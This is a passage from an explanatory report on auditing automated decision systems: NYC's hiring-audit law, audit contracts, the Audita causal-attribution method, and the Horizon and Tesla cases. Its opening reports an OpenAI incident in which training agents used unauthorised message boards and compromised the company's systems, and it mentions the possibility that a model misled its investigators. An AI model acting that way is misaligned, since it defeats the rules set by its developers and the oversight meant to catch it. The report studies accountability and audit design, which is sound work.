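- **Dates.** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven. Six resembled questions that METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misconduct. They left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and own investigation were adequate.
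- **Access.** The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not run the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report contained more than 100. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether the redactions mattered, and wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

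These terms are arguably too narrow for an audit. OpenAI was the party under investigation, yet it chose the period, supplied the data and could cut the text. The excluded questions include those most likely to embarrass it. The investigators also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the evidence, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. They acknowledge that they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

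Refusing a fee did not remove the pressure to please the company either. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The prospect of future access seems to have influenced them much as the prospect of future fees influenced auditors in Gujarat, but less strongly.

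The investigators reply that the exercise sets a strong precedent. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions, and supplied more data when they used their drafts to point out gaps. Without that cooperation, the public would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's account.

Both sides have a point. The report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it was not meant to settle whether OpenAI had been careful enough. The footnote about drafting is more useful than a routine declaration of independence because it shows readers where to be cautious. The precedent is weaker than it looks, since the next company can offer two days and 285 transcripts, or no access at all.

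### New York City's hiring-audit law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, with the date it began using the tool. The summary must show how many applicants fell into each category and how many the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city.

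The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or supplier, or has a financial interest in either. But they let the employer choose and pay the auditor, just as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid theirs. The law also sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the model, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

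The required measure can also fail to reveal the problem. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. The pass rates in the full hiring log gave a ratio of 0.67, but if 46% of group A and 53% of group B scored above the median, the published ratio would be 0.87, which is above four-fifths.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test, and outsiders can't see how they decided. Wright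 and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this result, in which a missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or did an audit and decided not to publish it.

A decision log could settle many of these cases. If it showed that recruiters confirmed almost every low score, the employer would struggle to argue that the score was a minor factor. But the employer holds the log, and the law doesn't require the employer to show it to anyone who doubts the exemption.

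Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues estimate that fines could total up to $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help someone bring one.

Existing audits are often hard to find and incomplete. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports that covered 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had posted a new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, and one report vanished before the researchers had saved it properly. The researchers knew of no public repository. Even a simple one that stored each report's hash and date would reveal later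 replacements.

Missing data also weakened the results. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold, depending on the sex and race of the applicants for whom this information was missing. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that if an employer never collected applicants' sex and race, even a large set of past applications may not yield a statistically significant result without synthetic data. The auditor may also lack access to the supplier's model and training data, because the law places its duties on employers, most of whom lease their tools.

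In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. This recheck suggests that a low number of recorded breaches is weak evidence of compliance. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

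### Newer rules

Some newer state laws rely on notices rather than compulsory audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two of them. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and has required them to tell employees when they use it for covered decisions. By June the state had postponed the detailed rules on notices. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to disclose the tool's name, its purpose and the data it analyses. Connecticut's law doesn't require a bias audit, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to commission an audit and to prefer a lenient auditor.

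As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by auditors. A public register would make it easier to check who an auditor is and harder for a discredited auditor to resume work unnoticed. The register alone would not stop clients from choosing and paying their own auditors.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that shuts out its auditor breaks its promise without breaking the law. The accord also concerns AI developers, and gives nobody a right to inspect an ordinary employer's hiring log.

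### What the audit contract should say

Where the law leaves these matters open, they depend on the contract. The employer should agree on some terms with the supplier before any audit begins, because the auditor will need the supplier's help. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to make suppliers promise to support audits and give notice of changes to their tools. The terms below are recommendations for the hiring log, and the time periods are only suggestions.

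| Subject | Term | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A random draw from an agreed list selects the auditor for three years; the employer cannot dismiss her because of a finding | Shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Payment | The employer pays a fixed fee to a third party in advance; the auditor does no other work for the employer or supplier until two years after the audit | Fees or future work that depend on the result |
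| Scope | The auditor sets the questions and may extend the dates if the evidence leads outside them | An inquiry that stops short of the cause |
| Access | She can search the employer's and supplier's logs and the independent recorder's copy, draw her own samples, and interview staff without their managers | Records that the employer has selected |
| Preservation | Nobody deletes relevant records between notice of the audit and the end of any dispute | Evidence that expires during the audit |
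| Analysis tools | She chooses her own software, and the fee covers it | Dependence on the audited company's model |
| Rechecking | A second auditor repeats a random 20% of the checks | Invented or careless findings |
| Publication | The employer has 14 days to correct facts and request redactions in listed categories; the report marks each redaction, and a neutral expert settles disputes | Cuts that hide damaging findings |
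| Refusals | The report lists each request that the employer or supplier refused or answered late | Gaps that readers cannot see |

The employer needs protection too. The auditor will handle thousands of applications, so the contract should require secure storage, limit copying and set a date for destroying her working files. It can also cap her hours, as long as she can report which questions she had no time to answer. An open-ended scope will alarm an employer with weak records, and a reasonable compromise is to let the neutral expert decide whether an extension is justified.

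The rejected applicant depends on these terms but can't enforce a contract she never signed. The contract should therefore give a union or regulator the right to enforce it, and to receive the auditor's full report at the same time as the employer. If the employer insists on narrower terms, the auditor should list them on the report's first page, so that readers see the limits before the findings.

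## Using the log when parties dispute responsibility

An auditor with full access may establish exactly what happened to the rejected applicant without settling who is responsible. Suppose the audit report shows that the supplier's model misread her CV and scored it 41, that the employer's software wrongly recorded her forklift licence as expired, and that no recruiter opened the file. Each party can accept those facts and still blame the others. A court or insurer has to work out which of these failures caused the rejection. It also has to decide what to assume where the log is missing or unreliable, and that assumption alone can determine the outcome.

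### Why naming one culprit fails

The usual test for a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it, which lawyers call the but-for test. It works well for a single fault, but it gives odd answers in three common situations:

- Two causes may each be enough. The score of 41 was below the cut-off, and the software also rejects anyone without a valid licence. If the model had scored her correctly, the licence error would still have rejected her, and the reverse is also true. The but-for test therefore clears both companies.
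- One cause may pre-empt another. Suppose the software checked the licence first and sent the rejection at 14:00, and the score of 41 arrived at 14:02. Only the licence error rejected her, but the test clears it, because the score would have had the same effect two minutes later.
- Somebody may have failed to act. If a recruiter should have checked the file and didn't, an investigator who searches the log for a faulty message will pick somebody who sent one.

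Joint responsibility may be more common than it seems. In Du and Chen's maths tests, several language models solved each problem and another, the aggregator, combined their answers. A solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible for 138 of 145 harmful incidents. This result depends heavily on the researchers' decision to give the aggregator a duty that would have prevented most errors, but many real procedures, including the hiring process, also have a reviewer with such a duty.

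### How Audita grades responsibility

Du and Chen designed Audita to handle shared, pre-empted and omitted causes. Applied to the hiring system, it would work like this:

1. Each participant signs its messages, cites the earlier ones it acted on, and states the effect each message should have, such as "mark this application as rejected".
2. After a complaint, somebody defines the outcome to explain, for example "the software rejected an applicant who met the requirements".
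3. Audita follows the citations back from that outcome and collects every message that could have contributed. It adds any message that somebody had a duty to send and did not.
4. It checks whether each message's stated effect really happened and led on to the outcome. If not, it discards the message as a cause.
5. It looks for the smallest sets of messages and omissions without which the outcome would not have happened.
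6. It reruns the events without each set to confirm the result, and reports only the causes that pass.

Each set then receives a degree of responsibility, based on work by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of messages and omissions in the set, and |W| is the number of other facts that Audita has to hold at their actual values for the test to work. W is empty in all the kinds of incident that Du and Chen model, so the degree is one divided by |X|. A party's degree is the highest degree of any set that contains one of its messages or omissions.

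Suppose for now that the recruiter isn't involved, and that the score and the employer's licence rule would each have rejected the applicant. Correcting only one of them wouldn't change the decision, so the smallest set contains both. |X| is 2 and |W| is 0, so the supplier and the employer each get 1/2. If the licence rule had rejected her before the score arrived, Audita would discard the score at step 4 and give the employer 1.

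Suppose the licence was recorded correctly, but the score was wrong and a recruiter skipped a review that would have caught the error. Either a correct score or the review would have prevented the rejection on its own. Each is therefore a set of one, so the supplier and the recruiter both get a responsibility of 1.

The degrees in that example add up to 2, so they are not shares of the blame, and a judge could not use them to divide damages. The degree also falls as more parties make the same mistake. If a background-check company had also independently rejected the applicant, everyone's degree would drop to 1/3, even though nobody would have behaved better.

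### Causing harm and breaking a duty

Audita reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as lawyers do in negligence cases. A report that names one culprit can't make these distinctions. For example, the email provider that delivered the rejection may have helped cause it without breaching any duty. A recruiter who skipped a review that could not have changed the result breached a duty but did not cause the rejection.

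Someone has to write down each party's duties beforehand, and the verdict depends heavily on what they write. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. An employer that wrote the list of duties alone could leave out the recruiter's duty to review low scores, and no one could then be found in breach of it. The employer and the supplier should agree on the duties in their contract and give the list to an applicant who sues, because she can't judge the verdict without it.

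### Audita's assumptions and theorems

Audita's full guarantees hold only if events can be replayed exactly, all influence passes through recorded messages, and nobody steals the signing keys. When a supplier's shared servers make exact replay impossible, Audita repeats the events many times and gives a statistical answer.

On these assumptions, Du and Chen prove five theorems:

1. Audita never finds a party culpable if that party's own verified conduct kept to the registered duties, even if everyone else conspires against it.
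2. Conspirators can turn an innocent party into a genuine cause. A supplier could rig its service to return a low score whenever the employer included a correctly completed postcode, and a fair score otherwise. Audita would then produce evidence that identifies the supplier's trick.
3. Nobody can clear themselves by deleting evidence, because Audita traces each gap to the author of the missing message.
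4. No auditor who relies only on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm, because people who follow rules can make honest mistakes.
5. Conspirators can't use the evidence of a trick to frame someone else, either by blaming a harmless departure from the rules or by flooding the record with irrelevant ones.

Deletion can still hurt another party. When the supplier's score and the employer's licence rule are both wrong, and either error alone would have caused the decision, the employer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the supplier then deletes its score, the employer's degree becomes a range from 1/2 to 1, because the licence rule might have been the only cause. Du and Chen reply that a judge who gives the accused the benefit of the doubt would still use 1/2. But civil courts usually decide what is more likely than not,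 so the wider range could influence them.

By the fourth theorem, a supplier that tested its model as agreed and reported every known fault would not be culpable under Audita if the model misread a CV. The supplier might still have to pay, because some laws make a manufacturer liable even if it was not careless.

### Audita's results

Du and Chen measure error as the total gap between the degrees of responsibility that a method reports and the correct ones, so lower is better. On the maths problems, a language model that read the transcript and named a culprit had an error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.159 without access to the correct answers. The best of the other methods was the Shapley value, at 0.223, which comes from game theory and averages what each participant adds to every possible group. With the smallest of the three language models tested, the Shapley value did better than Audita.

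On CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot incidents, Audita made no errors on any of the five main structures. In a test of 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible, Audita blamed nobody, while the language-model judges named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". When the researchers added forged messages to an unsigned log, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. The forgeries had no effect when the log was signed.

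The paper is a preprint. The researchers built CulpaBench themselves and computed its correct answers with the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. A perfect score therefore shows that the software applies the definition correctly in simulated incidents, but it doesn't show that a judge would agree with the definition.

Audita's computing time roughly doubles with each additional possible cause, from about one second for eight to 62 seconds for 14. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita missed some of the responsibility but assigned none wrongly. It can analyse only an event that happens at a particular time, so it could examine one applicant's rejection but not a selection-rate ratio that drifted down over a year without crossing any threshold.

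### Asking a language model who was at fault

Most companies don't have signed messages that cite one another, so an investigator may give the log to a language model and ask who caused the failure. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, tests how well language models do this on 184 logs from groups of AI agents that failed a task. People had marked the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The low accuracy figures that Du and Chen cite for AI judges come from this benchmark.

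Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best methods in 2025, all logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Five newer models, logs averaging 9 steps | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Five newer models, logs averaging 29 steps | 57–82% | 25–39% |

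The comparison is rough because the newer percentages appear to come from only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. One more correct answer on a long log would raise a model's score on that group by almost four percentage points. Even the best result identifies the wrong step nearly half the time. That may be accurate enough to show an investigator where to start reading, but it is far too inaccurate for deciding who pays.

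The benchmark also accepts only one culprit per log. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of its logs, a supervising agent stayed silent through the decisive error but was not named as the culprit. Audita has little advantage on Who&When, whose logs nobody can rerun. A reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the three judge methods tested on the same model. It named the right step 32.1% of the time, more often than two of those methods.

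A model's internal activity may also contain information missing from its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of seven small open models as the models processed the logs. For one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with at most 14.3% when they asked the model directly. The classifier was trained on logs from the same benchmark, so it might do worse on logs from elsewhere. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier could refuse.

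### Tracing the text when the log is missing

Sometimes only the final text survives, for example because somebody pasted an agent's work into an email. *Implicit execution tracing*, the method in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), can recover some of the missing information if the developer gave each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys measures which one best fits each stretch of text and marks the points where the best fit changes.

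Nian and colleagues report that, in tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent and recovered most of the order of the agents' passages. In a harder test without agent identifiers, it got 21% to 24% of attributions right, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The researchers call this result non-trivial, but if the measures are comparable, a random choice among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time.

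The method can show which agent wrote a passage, but not who told it to or whether it broke a rule. It also needs a reasonable amount of text. *TRACE* (2026) notes that agents' decisions usually end up as structured records of tool calls, which lose most of the signal in the original words. A rejection email might therefore show which agent drafted it, but a score of 41 would not. The employer also has to trust whoever keeps the keys, because that person could write text that appears to come from any of the agents.

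### The Post Office Horizon cases

A careful causal analysis doesn't help someone who can't get the records. Between 2000 and 2015, more than 700 people who ran local post offices in Britain were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, largely on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for the Post Office. Horizon often showed money as missing when it was not.

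Fujitsu held the full audit data, which recorded each keystroke and transaction. A sub-postmaster could print only limited reports covering recent weeks and had to rely on the Post Office to request anything more. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu covered a limited number of requests a year. In many of the 39 cases in which the Court of Appeal quashed convictions in 2021, the Post Office had never obtained the audit data. Seema Misra's lawyers argued repeatedly before her 2010 trial that they could not test Horizon without more disclosure, but the trial went ahead. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

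The defendants also lacked the record of Horizon's faults. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office knew of bugs that a sub-postmaster could not have noticed and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. In 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

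Better tamper-evidence would have done little to prevent this. Fujitsu's witnesses told courts that the company computed checksums, which serve the same purpose as hashes, when it archived the data and checked them again on retrieval. The checksums could show that an archived transaction was unchanged, but not that a bug had created it. Horizon's defendants therefore needed Fujitsu's list of known defects at least as much as they needed their own transactions. Hashes in a hiring log have the same limitation, so the log should also include the supplier's list of known defects and the dates when the supplier learned of them.

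### The English presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Bird & Bird's *Computer-Generated Evidence* explains that the presumption applies in both civil and criminal cases. If the other side produces such evidence, the party relying on the computer has to show that it was working properly. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that evidence of a malfunction is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system.

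The law used to work the other way in criminal cases. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors had to show that a computer was operating properly before a court would admit a statement it produced. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000, on the Law Commission's advice. The Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change. It also cites the barrister Paul Marshall's criticism that the Commission wrongly believed most computer errors were either obvious to the operator or caused by what the operator typed.

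Parliament quashed the remaining Horizon convictions in May 2024 but has been slower to change the presumption. In January 2025 the government opened a consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). According to Mayer Brown (2025), its central proposal is to distinguish evidence that a device merely records, such as a text message, from evidence that software generates, including AI output. The presumption might then no longer apply to the applicant's score of 41, which software generated, whereas her email to the employer would count as recorded evidence.

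The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* gives two reasons for caution about changing the presumption that computers work correctly. Fraud prosecutions can involve thousands of digital documents, and proving that every device worked would delay them. The ministry also blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which no change to the presumption could have fully prevented. Both points are fair, but a prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked would have needed the audit data and the list of bugs, and would have found them harder to ignore.

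In February 2026, the legal charity JUSTICE supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence in criminal cases (JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026)). When the House of Lords returned to the issue on 10 March, members expected the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead and leave the legal presumption on computer evidence in place. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how an accused person could argue that a computer was wrong without proper access to it. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion". The presumption had not been repealed by the March debate, and changing only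 the criminal rules would not help an applicant suing her employer.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In one American case, a claimant found data that a company had said it did not have. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He reached for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

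A Tesla recorded what its cameras and software detected before a crash. Within minutes, it sent this "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the police and the claimants' lawyers for years that it did not have the data, *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025. The claimants hired a hacker, who examined a copy of the data on the car's computer and found traces of the upload. Tesla then located the file on its servers. Its lawyers told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had not deliberately hidden anything.

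On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Since juries don't give reasons, nobody can tell how much the missing data contributed to the punitive damages. The data also helped the claimants directly, because their experts used them to argue that the system had detected the hazard but not responded adequately.

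Unlike the jury's percentages, Audita's degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. If an attentive driver alone or a timely warning alone would have prevented the crash, Audita would give McGee and Tesla a degree of 1 each. The jury also had to judge how badly each had behaved, which no causal formula can determine.

The claimants found the file because the car's computer kept traces showing that it had sent the file elsewhere. If an employer and its supplier exchanged signed receipts for each application, they would leave the same kind of trace.

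### The EU Product Liability Directive

Claimants should not have to rely on a hacker to recover a log, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives them other ways to obtain it. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must have national rules in place. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

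Suppose the applicant eventually gets the warehouse job and an AI-controlled forklift injures her. She still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier:

- If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way.
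- If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the forklift was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the forklift broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The directive's recitals include a product that lacks the logging the law requires.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.

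The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and a good log is the obvious way to do it. The manufacturer also has a reason to keep the log for longer than the AI Act's six months, because the directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The overall limit is ten years, which can extend to 25 for injuries that appear slowly.

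The rules still leave gaps. The sanction for non-disclosure works poorly against a manufacturer that recorded nothing, because it has no log to disclose. The claimant then has to show that the law required logging or that proof is excessively difficult. Another gap arises if her employer holds the log. Using the forklift does not by itself make the employer a manufacturer, so she would have to rely on national rules to obtain the log.

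The directive offers the rejected applicant almost nothing because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not qualify. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive with similar disclosure rules that would have applied to companies using high-risk AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

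A woman rejected by a hiring model may have to rely on equality law if the employer has no usable log. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less than men on average under a pay system so opaque that they could not tell why, and the Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate. The case concerned pay, and courts may not treat every hiring model the same way. But an employer with no usable log could face the same burden of proof if its figures showed women failing the screening more often than men.

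### What each rule rewards

These presumptions affect whether an employer gains financially from keeping a complete log. Suppose 100 rejected applicants sue for €20,000 each, and 30 of them have valid claims. With a complete log that courts read correctly, the employer pays those 30 a total of €600,000. If it has no log and courts must presume that its system worked, perhaps only five applicants can prove their case with other evidence, and it pays €100,000. If courts must presume that the system failed and the employer can't rebut this, it pays all 100 applicants a total of €2 million. Keeping the log therefore costs the employer €500,000 under the first presumption and saves it €1.4 million under the second.

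Actual court rules are less extreme. English civil courts can assume the worst about evidence that a party withholds. In 1722, a judge told a jury to do this when a goldsmith would not produce a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic records that it should have preserved for a lawsuit. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, but only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

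| Rule | Good log | Poor log | No log |
|---|---|---|---|
| English presumption | Protects an operator in the right; shows opponents any faults | Courts presume it accurate until someone finds contrary evidence | Leaves both sides with little evidence |
| US Rule 37(e) | Operator must preserve it once it expects a lawsuit | No penalty for fields it never recorded | No penalty unless the operator lost records it had to preserve |
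| EU Product Liability Directive | Helps the manufacturer to rebut a presumed defect | Court may presume a defect if proof is too difficult | Court may also presume a defect if the law required logging |
| EU equality law | Helps the employer to explain its decisions | An opaque process may count against it | The same, once figures suggest discrimination |

The English presumption creates the worst incentive, because an operator can benefit from a log that looks authoritative but contains too little to challenge. Rule 37(e) discourages deliberate destruction of records, but it doesn't penalize a company for never recording recruiters' reviews. The EU directive gives manufacturers the strongest reason to log properly, though only for the harms it covers.

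A rule that punished every gap in the log would push operators to keep applicants' personal data for as long as anyone could sue, and a small employer could lose a case because a disk had failed. A fairer rule would presume against the operator only on facts it had a duty to record, and would let the operator rebut the presumption with other evidence. An employer that deleted an application on schedule, before any complaint, would not be at fault, but one that never recorded whether a recruiter reviewed the file would have to prove that somebody did.

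The employer and its supplier can adopt that rule by contract, without waiting for legislation. A company that fails to produce its part of the log for a disputed application would pay the applicant's claim, unless it shows that the missing record would have made no difference. Each company would then have a financial reason to record its part properly and to check regularly that it can still retrieve it.
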